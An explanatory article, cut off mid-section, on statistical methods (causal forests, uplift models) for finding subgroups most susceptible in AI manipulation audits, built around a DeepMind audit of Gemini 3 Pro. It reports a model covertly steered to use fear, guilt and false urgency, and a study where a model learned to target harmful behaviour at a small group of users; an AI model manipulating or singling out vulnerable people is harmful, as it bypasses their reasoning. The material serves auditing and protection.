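# Finding susceptible subgroups after a manipulation audit with treatment-effect and slice-discovery methods

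## What a manipulation audit records and why its average can hide a small group

A manipulation audit is a study that measures how often an AI system manipulates the people who talk to it, how far it changes their beliefs or choices, or both. Manipulation here means influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, for instance by frightening them or misrepresenting the facts, whereas rational persuasion gives them evidence they can weigh. The main result is usually an average, such as how many points further people who talked to the AI moved than people who did not. That average can look small even if a few people moved a great deal. Statisticians, economists and marketing analysts have built methods that search data from completed studies for such people, but what these methods can find depends heavily on what the audit recorded.

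### Google DeepMind's audit of Gemini 3 Pro

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a large recent audit from Google DeepMind, reports nine experiments on the Google language model Gemini 3 Pro. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health, and had 10,101 participants, with 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India.

Participants began by marking their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments this was their support for a proposal such as police use of live facial recognition. In finance they split a hypothetical sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and in health they chose between two invented food supplements. The researchers then assigned each person at random to one of three conditions, with about a third in each:

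- In the control condition people met no AI. They turned over cards with short written arguments.
- Under non-explicit steering they chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. Its system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation) gave it a covert goal, to win the person over to one side, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive.
- Under explicit steering the prompt gave the model a covert goal and also told it to use particular manipulative tactics.

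The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison shows what a chat with the AI adds beyond one-sided text. This is a tougher test than comparing the chat with no influence at all. Afterwards, participants marked their view again and faced choices that seemed to have real stakes, such as signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment.

The team made two separate kinds of measurement. One, propensity, is how often the model tries to manipulate, measured as the share of its replies that contain at least one of eight cues, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. A second language model checked replies for these cues, in the policy conversations only, and flagged 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. These rates are uncertain because the judging model matched experts on about 95% of clear examples but agreed with human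 raters only 57% of the time on a set of deliberately hard cases.

Efficacy is whether people changed. Someone whose first view leaned the AI's way (or sat exactly at 50) counted as "strengthened" if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. Someone who leaned the other way counted as "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. The two behavioural outcomes were committing in principle, such as by signing the petition or requesting professional advice, and committing money. The table gives the odds ratios that Akbulut and colleagues report, which are the odds of each outcome with the AI divided by the odds with the cards. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and an asterisk marks a ratio whose 95% confidence interval excludes 1.

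| Outcome | Steering | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | Explicit | 1.46* | 4.76* | 1.04 |
| | Non-explicit | 1.39* | 3.53* | 0.73* |
| Flipped belief | Explicit | 2.10* | 3.44* | 1.42* |
| | Non-explicit | 1.83* | 3.05* | 0.79 |
| Commitment in principle | Explicit | 1.34* | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| | Non-explicit | 1.25* | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Commitment of money | Explicit | 1.25 | 1.52* | 1.16 |
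| | Non-explicit | 1.25 | 1.38* | 1.02 |

The AI's effect stands out in finance, where 327 of the 502 people (65%) whose first allocation went against the explicitly steered AI's goal ended up on its side, compared with 153 of 435 (35%) among those who read cards. In health the AI had little effect, and under non-explicit steering it strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. This may be partly because the health cards, which were presented as reviews by other users, worked unusually well. Explicit steering produced more than three times the rate of manipulative cues in the policy conversations, yet across all domains the two AI conditions differed significantly in only three of twelve comparisons. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, DeepMind's own summary of the work, King (2026) warns that behaviour in a controlled study does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

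None of these figures shows which participants changed their minds. The researchers did ask participants about their AI literacy, their attitude to AI and, depending on the domain, their financial literacy, appetite for financial risk or attention to their own health. The paper reports no analysis of the effects by any of these traits. Such an analysis would also have been hard to trust, because the questions came after the conversation. A search for susceptible people needs pre-treatment traits, which are characteristics measured before the AI could have altered them. Someone whom a chatbot has just talked out of an investment may well rate their own grasp of AI lower than they would have before the conversation. If low self-rated literacy then accompanies large changes of mind, the auditor can't tell whether the low literacy led to the change or the change lowered the rating.

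*AI Watchdog* (2026), an experiment with a tool that alerts users to manipulative turns in a chat, asked about trust in AI and susceptibility to misinformation after the task to avoid priming people. A questionnaire in a separate session, some days before the audit, would avoid priming and also keep the audit from affecting the answers, though some people would drop out between sessions.

The DeepMind data include two things that predate the conversation for everyone, the person's first view and their country. The team tested country and found differences on every outcome in every domain, with India differing from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 paired comparisons. But these tests pooled the three conditions, so a country would stand out whether its people signed more petitions after reading cards or gave way more to the AI. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Heterogeneity and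 Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* that a group with a high risk of some outcome need not respond differently to the treatment. To learn whether Indian participants were more susceptible, one would measure the gap between AI and cards within each country and compare the gaps.

### Potential outcomes and the conditional average

Under the standard definition of an effect, each person has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the score they would end with after talking to the manipulating AI, and Y(0) is the score they would end with in the comparison condition. The person's treatment effect is Y(1) − Y(0). A woman who would finish at 70 after the chat and at 55 after the cards has an effect of 15 points.

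Each person either meets the AI or doesn't, so nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, or the AI's effect on that person. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. A randomized experiment estimates the average effect instead. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so the mean score of those who met the AI estimates E[Y(1)], the mean score if everyone had met it, and the mean score of the others estimates E[Y(0)], the mean score if nobody had. The difference between the two group means estimates the average treatment effect.

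The finance figures above are consistent with very different effects on individuals. With the explicitly steered AI 65% of people flipped, and with cards 35% did. The AI may have flipped 30% of all people, each of whom would have stayed put with cards, and made no difference to anyone else. Or the people who flip with the AI may be almost entirely different from those who flip with cards, in which case the AI caused about 65% of people to flip and kept about 35% from flipping. Many possibilities between these two would also produce the same counts.

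Holland sets out two assumptions needed to measure an effect by putting one person through both conditions. The response must not depend on when it is measured, and the first exposure must not change the response to the second. Neither assumption is testable, and the second seems very unlikely to hold for persuasion, which aims to change what people think. Researchers can still get closer to a within-person comparison by giving each person different tasks under each condition. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), each participant did three tasks with no AI, three with an ordinary chatbot and three with a chatbot prompted to make them feel confident in whatever they already leaned towards, plus a tenth task of a randomly chosen type. A design like this removes much of the noise from differences between people, but it still never shows the same person making the same decision with and without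 the AI.

Between the individual and the whole population there is a middle level, and it is where the search for susceptible people takes place. The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is the average effect among people who share given characteristics:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

X stands for the recorded traits and x for particular values of them, such as "over 60 and rarely uses AI". An auditor can estimate τ(x) by comparing people with those traits who met the manipulating model with those who did not. If τ(x) changes as a trait changes, the trait is a moderator. A susceptible subgroup is a group, described by pre-treatment traits, whose treatment effect is clearly larger than other people's. The overall average effect is the mean of the CATEs, each weighted by how many people it covers, or τ = E{τ(X)} (*A First Course in Causal Inference*, 2023).

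A CATE can differ widely from an individual person's effect. Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE) and "Individual Treatment Effects"*, gives an example in which a person's effect is 1 + x + z, but the researcher has recorded only x. The standard deviation of z is three times that of x. When the correlation between them is −1/3, z cancels x on average, so the CATE is 1 at every value of x and the treatment appears to have the same mild effect on everyone. Yet the individual effects have a standard deviation of about 2.8 and are negative for roughly 36% of people, which no analysis of x would reveal.

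The same limit applies to an audit. If recent bereavement makes people susceptible but the questionnaire asked only about age and education, the estimated CATEs may be nearly flat. Each set of traits to condition on also defines its own CATE. In Vegetabile's second example, a fully randomised experiment, the effect is larger for people at the extremes of one trait and smaller for people at the extremes of another. Both patterns are correct because they are CATEs for different traits.

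### Susceptible people and targeted people

Suppose an audit finds that people over 70 moved 15 points and everybody else moved 3. Older people may be more susceptible, giving way more readily to the same arguments. Or the AI may have targeted them, inferring from their messages that they were anxious or trusting and pressing them harder. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) shows that targeting is possible in practice: a model learned to behave harmfully only towards the 2% of simulated users whose feedback rewarded that behavior.

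The remedy depends on this difference. If the AI singles out older users, its developer needs to correct that fault in the model. If it treats everyone alike but older users are more easily swayed, retraining it to treat users equally would change nothing, so the remedy has to be less manipulation overall or added protection for the people at risk.

Textbook causal inference usually assumes that a treatment has no hidden variation. Vegetabile lists this assumption, which holds when, for example, every 100 mg aspirin tablet is equivalent. It often fails in epidemiology. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* uses the example of "starting breastfeeding", which covers mothers who stop after a few weeks and mothers who continue for months, so an estimated effect depends on the mix of these versions. A chatbot violates the assumption much more severely because it writes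 a new treatment for every person, partly in response to what that person has just typed.

So the CATE in an ordinary audit is the effect of being assigned to this AI, including whatever the AI then chose to do with people of that kind. That may be the right quantity for somebody deciding whether to release the model, but it doesn't separate the effect of the AI's behaviour from that of people's receptiveness. Akbulut and colleagues face this problem when they discuss why finance, policy and health came out so differently, which could be because of the model's behaviour, the participants' receptiveness, or an interaction of the two.

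The conversation logs help a little, because an auditor can count manipulative cues for older and younger users and compare the rates. But the AI's messages are reactions to what the person says. In the DeepMind data, people changed their minds less in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt. These appeals may backfire, or the model may have used them when a person was already resisting, in which case the number of cues partly measures the person's resistance. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) describes a cleaner design, in which the researcher picks the AI's message at random at a chosen turn, so that what the person said earlier can't determine which message comes next. The result applies only to the kinds of conversation in which the researcher stepped in. Auditors have to plan for this design from the start, because they can't recover the effect from the logs if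 they randomised only the choice between AI and cards.

### An invented audit of 4,000 people

Some made-up numbers show how completely an average can swallow a small group. An audit has 4,000 participants, 2,000 in each arm. The outcome is a score from 0 to 100 for how far a person ends up agreeing with the position that the AI promotes, and scores within each arm have a standard deviation of 20. The AI moves 80 of the 4,000 people, or 2%, by 30 points. It moves the other 3,920 by 2 points. The average effect is

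0.02 × 30 + 0.98 × 2 = 2.56 points.

If nobody were especially susceptible and everyone moved by 2, the average would be 2.00, so the 80 people add 0.56. That is less than the standard error of the average (the typical size of its chance error), which is 20 × √(1/2,000 + 1/2,000), or about 0.63. The audit would probably report a clear effect of between one and four points, but readers could not tell from that result whether a small group was especially susceptible or everyone moved by 2.56.

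The spread of the scores doesn't reveal the group. If the standard deviation is 20 without manipulation, an extra 28 points for 2% of people raises it to about 20.4 in the AI arm. That increase of about 0.4 is smaller than the chance error on a difference between two such standard deviations, which is about 0.45.

A bigger audit would reduce the error on the average of 2.56, but the average would still hide the effect on the 80. Knowing who they are would help. With 40 of them in each arm, the estimated effect among them would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, and an effect of 30 points is more than six times that. If the auditor had named the right group before seeing the data, a single ordinary test would almost certainly have found the effect.

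Auditors name groups in advance, such as children or people on low incomes. These categories often come from law or common sense, and testing a handful of them is statistically straightforward. This method fails when the susceptible people don't fit neatly into any of the categories. Search methods instead use the audit data to find the groups.

That freedom makes false findings more likely. Say the audit recorded 20 yes-or-no traits. Single traits define 40 groups and pairs of traits define another 760, for a total of 800 candidates. Suppose one of these groups has 400 people, including all 80 of the susceptible ones. Its members move 7.6 points on average, 5.6 more than everyone else, and the standard error of that gap is about 2.1. If this were the only group tested, that would be decent evidence. Among 800 candidates, though, we would expect about three to look at least that strong by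 chance even if the AI affected everyone equally. Bi and colleagues describe small groups as hard to estimate and easy to discover by chance, and they warn that the usual error calculations overstate the evidence when an analyst finds a group and measures it on the same data.

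## How a causal forest estimates who is affected most

A causal forest is a machine-learning method that estimates the conditional average treatment effect (CATE) for people with any given combination of recorded traits. It builds many decision trees, each on a different random part of the data, and combines them. The method works best when effects vary across large parts of the sample. It works much less well for a group as small as 2% of the sample, which a single split can't isolate under the default settings of the usual software.

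### From a decision tree to a causal tree

An ordinary decision tree predicts an outcome by sorting people into groups. One split might separate people over 60 from everyone else, and further splits divide both groups. The final groups are called leaves, and the prediction for a new person is the mean outcome in that person's leaf. The standard algorithm, CART (classification and regression trees), tries every trait and every cut point, keeps the split that most reduces the squared error of the predictions, and repeats the search inside each new group. Because CART judges each split only by its immediate reduction in error, it passes over a split that is useless by itself even when that split would make a very good later split possible.

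An auditor needs a tree that predicts effects, but the squared error of a predicted effect depends on each person's true effect, which nobody can observe. The causal tree, which Susan Athey and Guido Imbens circulated in 2015 and published in 2016, instead picks the split that makes predicted effects vary the most, which an analyst can calculate without knowing anyone's true effect. *Estimation and Inference of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Random Forests* (Wager and Athey, 2015) adopts this rule and explains the reasoning behind it. In an ordinary tree, each prediction is a leaf mean, so the split with the smallest squared error is also the split whose predictions vary the most.

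The predicted effect in a leaf L is a difference between two means:

τ̂(L) = (mean outcome of people in L who met the AI) − (mean outcome of people in L who did not)

When a split divides a parent group of n people into groups of n₁ and n₂, the variance of the predicted effects is

Δ = (n₁n₂ / n²) × (τ̂₁ − τ̂₂)²

The second factor favors splits that separate people with different effects, and the first favors even splits. The first factor is 0.25 when the two groups are equal in size and 0.0196 when one of them holds 2% of the people, so the lopsided split needs a gap in effects about 3.6 times as large to get the same score. This handicap is justified because small groups give noisy estimates. If the AI affected everyone equally, the first factor would exactly offset the extra noise, and every split would have the same expected score.

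### Honest splitting

A tree chooses a split because the estimated effects in two groups are far apart, which is partly due to chance. If the final estimates come from the same people, they include the same chance difference. Suppose the AI in the invented audit had moved all 4,000 people by the same amount. A tree that searched 1,000 of them over 20 irrelevant yes-or-no traits, each held by half the people, would typically split on a trait with an apparent gap of more than 5 points, although the true gap is zero.

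Honest splitting, also due to Athey and Imbens, uses one part of the data to choose the splits and another to estimate the effect in each leaf. In the example above, the gap in the second part would average zero. *Significance-First Splitting* (2026) states that with the usual 50/50 division, the bias of the leaf estimates vanishes as the sample grows and their confidence intervals are valid. Wager and Athey allow the traits and treatment assignments in the estimation half to be used in choosing splits, but not the outcomes.

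Wager and Athey answer the criticism that honesty wastes half the data by pointing out that every tree draws its own halves, so each participant helps to choose splits in some trees and to estimate effects in others. Still, each tree has only half as many people to choose its splits with. *Honesty in Causal Forests* (2025) compares forests grown with and without honesty on 7,500 benchmark datasets and finds that honest forests can need up to 27% more data to reach the same accuracy. Honesty reduces accuracy when effects differ substantially between people and the data are good enough to reveal the differences, so the paper recommends against using it by default.

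That criticism concerns the accuracy of predicted effects for individuals. An auditor who reports the effect on the most affected group still has to measure it on outcomes that were not used to choose the group. The auditor can do this without honesty by growing the forest on part of the data and measuring the effect on the group in the rest. Like honesty, this keeps the search from biasing the reported effect but leaves fewer people for the search.

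### From one tree to a forest

Single causal trees are unstable. Huang, Tang and Kenney (2026), in *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects*, warn that even a little noise can make them overfit. Replacing a few participants might move the top split from age to education, and then everything below it changes as well. Their own remedy fits a flexible model first and then a simple tree to that model's predictions. A causal forest instead grows a large number of different trees:

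1. Draw a random subsample of the participants, without replacement.
2. Divide it at random into a splitting half and an estimation half.
3. Grow a tree on the splitting half, considering a random selection of traits at each split.
4. Sort the estimation half into the leaves and use their outcomes to estimate the effects.
5. Repeat this, typically a couple of thousand times, and combine the trees.

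In Wager and Athey's version the last step is a plain average over the B trees:

τ̂(x) = (1/B) × [τ̂₁(x) + τ̂₂(x) + … + τ̂_B(x)]

Different trees make different mistakes, so averaging them cancels much of the noise. In Wager and Athey's simulations, causal forests detected effects better than the older method of matching people with their nearest neighbours, particularly when many of the recorded traits were irrelevant. They also proved that, as the sample grows, the estimates become normally distributed around the true CATE. This proof matters more here than in most machine learning because nobody can check the estimates against the true effects, as they could check predicted house prices against real sales.

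The proof relies on conditions that an audit may not meet. Average outcomes must change gradually as traits change, which would not hold if susceptibility started abruptly. The traits must also be continuous, so the proof doesn't cover yes-or-no traits. Wager and Athey mention that averaging over trees smooths sharp boundaries, which reduces noise but makes estimates less accurate where a boundary is real.

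### Forest weights and the regression

Athey, Tibshirani and Wager (2016), in *Generalized Random Forests*, changed the way the trees are combined. Their method, published in its final form in 2019, uses the forest to decide which participants are most relevant to a person with traits x. The weight of participant i is

α_i(x) = (1/B) × Σ_b [1 / |L_b(x)| if i is in L_b(x), and 0 otherwise]

where L_b(x) is the set of people in the same leaf as x in tree b, and |L_b(x)| is their number. Somebody who shares a ten-person leaf with x in half of the trees, and no leaf in the others, gets a weight of 0.05. The weights add up to 1.

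The method then runs a single weighted regression on everyone. Before that, it centres the data. Let W_i be 1 if participant i met the AI and 0 if not. Two separate forests predict each person's outcome from their traits, m̂(X_i), and their probability of meeting the AI, ê(X_i). The centred values are what these predictions leave over:

Ỹ_i = Y_i − m̂(X_i) and W̃_i = W_i − ê(X_i)

The estimated effect at x is the slope of the weighted regression of Ỹ on W̃:

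τ̂(x) = Σ α_i(x)(W̃_i − W̄)(Ỹ_i − Ȳ) / Σ α_i(x)(W̃_i − W̄)²

Here W̄ and Ȳ are the weighted means of the centred values.

In a randomised audit, the auditor knows the probability of treatment. The grf-labs online guide to its grf software package explains how to supply this probability instead of estimating it. Centring the outcome is still useful because people who already agreed with the AI's position tend to finish with high scores in either arm. Removing the predictable part of each score makes the estimated effect less noisy.

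Even in an experiment, the probability of treatment can differ between people. Li, Pearson-Merkowitz and Yokum (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment*, studied a programme for 23,549 unemployed workers that took about 150 people a week, later 135, from a varying number of applicants. A person's chance of selection depended on the week, so the analysis had to allow for that. An audit that changed the ratio of its arms during recruitment would need the same adjustment.

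Running a regression for every possible cut point would be slow. So the algorithm runs it once in the parent group P and calculates roughly how far each person pushes the estimated effect up or down:

ρ_i = (W̃_i − W̄)(Ỹ_i − Ȳ − τ̂_P(W̃_i − W̄)) / V_P

where V_P is the variance of W̃ in the parent group. It then looks for the split that best separates high values of ρ from low ones, exactly as CART would for an ordinary outcome. *Generalized Random Forests using Fixed-Point Trees* (2023) replaces this approximation with one that needs less time and memory. For an audit of a few thousand people the gain hardly matters, since by grf-labs' account a forest on a million people with 30 traits takes about an hour on a large machine.

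### One tree in the invented audit

Suppose the 80 susceptible people in the invented audit, whom the AI moves by 30 points instead of 2, are the participants who were widowed in the past year. All 80 live alone, as do 320 other participants. The questionnaire asked about both traits and about 18 yes-or-no traits unrelated to susceptibility. This is an easy case because one recorded trait identifies the susceptible people perfectly.

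*Generalized Random Forests* (Tibshirani, Athey and colleagues, 2026), the manual for version 2.6.1 of the grf package, lists the default settings. Each tree draws half of the participants, which here is 2,000 people, about 40 of them recently widowed. With honesty, this sample is divided in half again, one half for choosing the tree's splits and the other for estimating effects. Each half has 1,000 people, about 20 of them recently widowed. Of those 20, about 10 met the AI and 10 didn't.

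The table compares the possible splits at the top of the tree. Chance adds 1.6 on average to each split's score.

| Split | People in the smaller group | True gap in effect (points) | Average score Δ | Allowed by default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recently widowed or not | 20 | 28 | 17.0 | No |
| Lives alone or not | 100 | 5.6 | 4.4 | Yes |
| Highest-scoring of the 18 irrelevant traits | Varies | 0 | 7.6 | Yes |

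The package excludes the split on widowhood, even though it has by far the highest average score and would otherwise win in about four trees out of five. The alpha setting, 0.05 by default, rules out any split that leaves one group with less than 5% of its parent's size. In a causal forest, size means the total variation in treatment, Σ(W_i − W̄)², so a group made up almost entirely of treated people counts as small. With equal arms, size is a quarter of the number of people. The parent has a size of 250 and the widowed group a size of 5, or 2% of the parent's. The widowed group does meet a separate requirement that each side of a split have at least five treated and five untreated people.

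The tree can still isolate the widowed people in two steps. If it first separates the 100 people who live alone, the widowed make up 20% of that group, and the next split can isolate them. But living alone has a weak signal because 80 of those 100 people are not susceptible, and it would beat all 18 irrelevant traits in only about a quarter of cases. If the tree splits on an irrelevant trait instead, the widowed still make up about 2% of each side. To satisfy the 5% rule when it isolates all 20 widowed people, the tree must first reach a group of no more than 400 that contains them.

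A continuous trait makes this easier. If the susceptible people were instead the 2% with the highest scores on a loneliness scale, the tree could first split off the top 5%, a group of 50 people with an average effect of 13.2 points, and then split that group again.

An auditor who suspects that a very small group exists can change the settings, at a price:

| Setting | Default | Possible change | Result in the invented audit | Cost |
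|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha | 0.05 | 0.01 | A group of 10 or more can split off from 1,000, so the widowed group qualifies | Many more tiny groups qualify, including false ones |
| honesty.fraction | 0.5 | 0.7 | About 28 widowed people for choosing splits | Only about 12 left for estimation |
| sample.fraction | 0.5 | 0.8 | About 64 widowed people per tree instead of 40 | No confidence intervals, which need 0.5 or less |

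Lowering alpha also makes the theory's conditions harder to meet. The results of Athey and colleagues require the subsamples to grow nearly as fast as the whole dataset, and the two growth rates must be closer still when alpha permits more lopsided splits. The package can tune alpha automatically, but it compares settings by their error over the whole sample, on which 2% of the people have little influence.

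Suppose a tree does isolate the widowed group. The estimation half then supplies about 10 people from each arm, so the estimated effect in that leaf has a standard error of 8.9 points. If the true effect is 30 points, a single tree might estimate it anywhere from the low teens to the high forties. Combining trees helps because they draw on different members of the group, but with only 80 members in the data, the forest's standard error can't fall below about 4.5 points.

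### Why rare, extreme effects shrink towards the average

Noise is not the only problem. Suppose that a quarter of the trees isolate the widowed group and that in the others a widowed person shares a leaf with a cross-section of participants, 2% of them widowed. The share of the forest's weight that falls on widowed people is then

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.265

and the predicted effect for a widowed person is about 2 + 0.265 × 28 = 9.4 points, less than a third of the true 30. If four-fifths of the trees isolated the group, the prediction would rise to 24.5. The rest of the weight falls on people who barely responded.

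Some shrinkage is desirable because it guards against extreme estimates that arise by chance. Bi and colleagues describe partial pooling, a standard statistical technique that pulls each group's estimate towards the common value, and does so more strongly when the group has little data. A forest's shrinkage has a similar benefit, but its strength depends on how often the trees happen to separate the group. A rule about lopsided splits can therefore cause heavy shrinkage even when the group's data are clear, as they are for the 80 people in the invented audit.

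The forest can rank people correctly even when it gets the size of the effect wrong. A prediction of 9.4 could still put widowed people at the top of the list, provided that noise doesn't lift others above them. To estimate the effect's size, the auditor should then compare the outcomes of widowed people who met the AI with those of widowed people who did not, preferably on holdout data, instead of quoting the forest's figure.

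Recent theory also gives reason to distrust trees' estimates for rare profiles. *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (2025) proves lower bounds on the error of methods that split data as CART does, and shows that these methods need not be uniformly accurate. A method can therefore have a small average error and still be badly wrong for some kinds of people. In the invented audit, for example, a model that predicted 2.56 points for everybody would have a typical (root-mean-square) error of only 3.9 points, yet it would miss the susceptible group entirely.

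### Reading the output

The forest predicts a CATE for each participant, usually with a confidence interval. For participants in the training data, the software uses only the trees whose random samples left them out. Auditors often plot the predictions as a histogram, but its width doesn't reliably show whether some people are especially susceptible, because noise widens it and shrinkage narrows it. Formal tests exist for this.

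A predicted CATE is an average effect for people with the same recorded traits, not the effect on an individual. Li and colleagues, whose programme raised annual wages by $1,153 on average, used a causal forest for an exploratory analysis and reported that all participants gained, with older and lower-income workers gaining most. A forest can support only the weaker claim that the predicted average effect was positive for every combination of recorded traits. The programme may have lowered some workers' wages without the forest showing it, either because those workers differed in unrecorded ways or because the forest averaged a small group of them with similar workers who gained.

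The intervals leave out error from trees that are too coarse, which *Significance-First Splitting* calls the dominant source of error in a forest's predictions. Wager and Athey calculate the intervals from how much the forest's estimate would change with a different sample of participants, and the grf package does something similar by comparing small groups of trees. In the example above, the interval would be centered near 9.4 and could easily exclude the true value of 30. Each interval's coverage also applies to only one person at a time. Even if the intervals worked perfectly, 2.5% of them would lie wholly above the true CATE. In an audit of 4,000 people, that is 100 on average, more than the 80 who are really susceptible.

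In grf, variable importance ranks traits by a weighted count of how often the forest split on each one in the top four levels of the trees. By default the weights fall with the square of the depth (1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16), so the top split carries about 70% of the total. A high score for age doesn't show whether older or younger people are more susceptible, and the measure comes with no significance test. Some trait will always rank highest, even if the AI affects everyone equally. Continuous traits are more likely than yes-or-no traits to be chosen by chance because they have more possible cut points, and two closely related traits may divide the score that one would get alone.

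The failure is worse in the invented audit. With the default settings, no tree can split on widowhood at the top, so the one trait that explains all the variation in the effects gets no importance from the level that is weighted most heavily. *Variable importance for causal forests* (2023) proposes a measure that divides the variation in the effects among the traits instead of counting splits. But this measure still describes the forest's estimates, so it can't recover an effect that the forest has smoothed away.

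A partial dependence plot does show direction. To draw one for age, the analyst sets every participant's age to 30, leaves their other traits alone, and averages the forest's predictions, then does the same for 31, 32 and so on:

PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ τ̂(age = v, participant i's other traits)

Because the plot is an average, it can understate the subgroup patterns an auditor is looking for. If a trait raised the effect by 28 points but only among the 10% of people who live alone, the plot would rise by 2.8 points. The plot also uses the forest's predictions for people who could hardly exist. A plot for widowhood would treat every married participant as recently widowed but still living with their spouse, and the forest has no data on such people.

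The best linear projection summarises the CATE as a straight-line function of chosen traits A:

τ(X) ≈ β₀ + β₁A₁ + β₂A₂ + …

The coefficients have signs and standard errors, so they supply both things that variable importance lacks. The software does not fit the line to the forest's predictions, which would carry the shrinkage over. It first corrects each prediction with the person's actual outcome, producing the score

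Γ_i = τ̂(X_i) + [(W_i − ê) / (ê(1 − ê))] × [Y_i − m̂(X_i) − (W_i − ê)τ̂(X_i)]

and then regresses these scores on the traits. When the probability of treatment is known, the scores have the right average within any group defined by pre-treatment traits, even if the forest is wrong about that group. A projection on widowhood in the invented audit would give a coefficient near 28 with a standard error of about 4.5, whether or not a single tree had ever split on widowhood.

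That is a large advantage for finding small groups, but only those the auditor has included in the projection. If widowhood mattered only in combination with another trait, the auditor would have to include that combination. Because the projection is linear, it can also miss curved relationships. If the youngest and oldest participants were highly susceptible and those in between were not, the coefficient on age could be close to zero. The standard errors don't account for how the auditor chose the traits, so an auditor who tries many projections and reports the most striking one reintroduces the problem that honest splitting was meant to solve.

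## How uplift models rank users by how much manipulation changes their choices

An uplift model scores people by how much a treatment changes the probability that they do something, such as buying a product or signing a petition. For a person with traits x, the uplift is

u(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, W = 1) − P(Y = 1 | X = x, W = 0)

where Y is 1 if the person makes the choice and W is 1 if they met the manipulating AI. In a randomised audit, this is the CATE for a yes-or-no outcome, so a causal forest is one way to estimate it. People who build uplift models usually care less about the exact size of each effect than about the order, because they want to know whom to deal with first.

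### From finding customers to finding people to protect

Uplift modelling developed in marketing, and *Adapting Neural Networks for Uplift Models* (2020) cites marketing work on it from as early as 1999. A company that sends a mailing gains only from customers who buy because of it. An ordinary classifier trained on a trial mailing predicts who will buy after receiving one. As *Boosting algorithms for uplift modeling* (2018) explains, this picks out the customers most likely to buy, many of whom would have bought anyway. It can also pick out customers who would have bought if the mailing hadn't annoyed them.

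Political campaigners have the same problem, since a leaflet urging people to vote is wasted on those who always vote and those who never will. *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning* (Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues, 2017) applies several of the methods below to two political field experiments. One tested a mailer meant to raise turnout, and the other doorstep conversations meant to reduce prejudice against gender-nonconforming people.

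An auditor uses the same mathematics as a marketer, but to find the people who most need protection. Both end up with a formula that computes a susceptibility score from a person's traits. A manipulator who obtained the formula could use it to choose victims, so publishing the fitted model is riskier than publishing a table of effects by band. Even a description of the most susceptible group, though, would help a manipulator find targets.

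### Five estimators and how each one fails

The simplest method trains one model on everybody, with W as one more input beside the traits. The analyst gets two predictions for each person, one with W set to 1 and one with W set to 0, and subtracts:

û(x) = μ̂(x, 1) − μ̂(x, 0)

Künzel and colleagues call this the S-learner, for "single". Training minimises the error in predicted outcomes, and W may reduce that error very little. In the invented audit of 4,000 people, the AI moves scores by 2.56 points on average and scores have a standard deviation of 20, so W explains about 0.4% of the variation. A model that penalises complexity could drop W and predict no effect on anyone. A linear model without interaction terms can't rank people even if it keeps W, because it predicts the same effect for everyone.

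The two-model method, or T-learner, makes sure that W counts. It trains one model on the people who met the AI and another on the people who did not:

û(x) = μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x)

The ranking depends on the difference between the two models' predictions, and their errors don't cancel, so it can be unreliable even if each model predicts outcomes well. Suppose each model's predictions are typically off by 3 points, which is good for a score that varies by 20. If the errors are independent, the difference is typically off by √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points. The true effects in the invented audit have a standard deviation of only 3.9 points, so much of the apparent variation in susceptibility would be prediction error.

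Künzel and colleagues illustrate this with a treatment that raises everyone's outcome by 1. Only ten people receive it, and the untreated group is much larger. With only ten data points, a sensible analyst fits a straight line to the treated group. The untreated group is large enough to fit a more detailed model, which has jumps because the outcomes do. Subtracting one model from the other gives an estimated effect that also jumps, although the true effect is the same for everyone.

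Penalties on complexity can produce the same illusion. *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (Nie and Wager, 2017) describes fitting a separate lasso (a regression that shrinks its coefficients towards zero) to each arm. The coefficients can shrink by different amounts in each arm, particularly if the arms differ in size. If the AI has no effect, a person's final view might rise by 0.5 points for each point of their first view in both arms. The lasso might estimate a slope of 0.45 in a large comparison arm and 0.30 in a small AI arm. If first views average 50, someone who began at 20 then has a predicted effect of (0.30 − 0.45) × (20 − 50) = 4.5 points, and someone who began at 80 has one of −4.5. The penalty alone creates this pattern, which an auditor could easily mistake for evidence that the AI works best on people who start out opposed.

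Künzel and colleagues proposed the X-learner mainly for experiments with one large arm and one small one:

1. Train μ̂₁ and μ̂₀ as in the two-model method.
2. For each person who met the AI, calculate D = Y − μ̂₀(X), their actual outcome minus the predicted outcome without the AI. For everybody else, calculate D = μ̂₁(X) − Y.
3. In each arm, train a model that predicts D from the traits. Call these τ̂₁ (AI arm) and τ̂₀ (comparison arm).
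4. Combine them as û(x) = g(x)τ̂₀(x) + (1 − g(x))τ̂₁(x), where g(x) is usually the probability of treatment.

In the example with ten treated people, g is close to zero, so nearly all the weight falls on τ̂₁. That model is fitted to ten values of D, each calculated from a real outcome and the well-estimated comparison model, and a straight line through them is close to the true constant. An audit might have similarly unequal arms if conversations with the AI cost far more than the comparison condition. If both arms are equally small, neither has a well-estimated model for the other to use. The X-learner did well in Künzel and colleagues' simulations, but no method was best in all of them.

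A different approach changes the outcome so that a single ordinary regression can predict the effect directly. With e as the probability of treatment, the transformed outcome is

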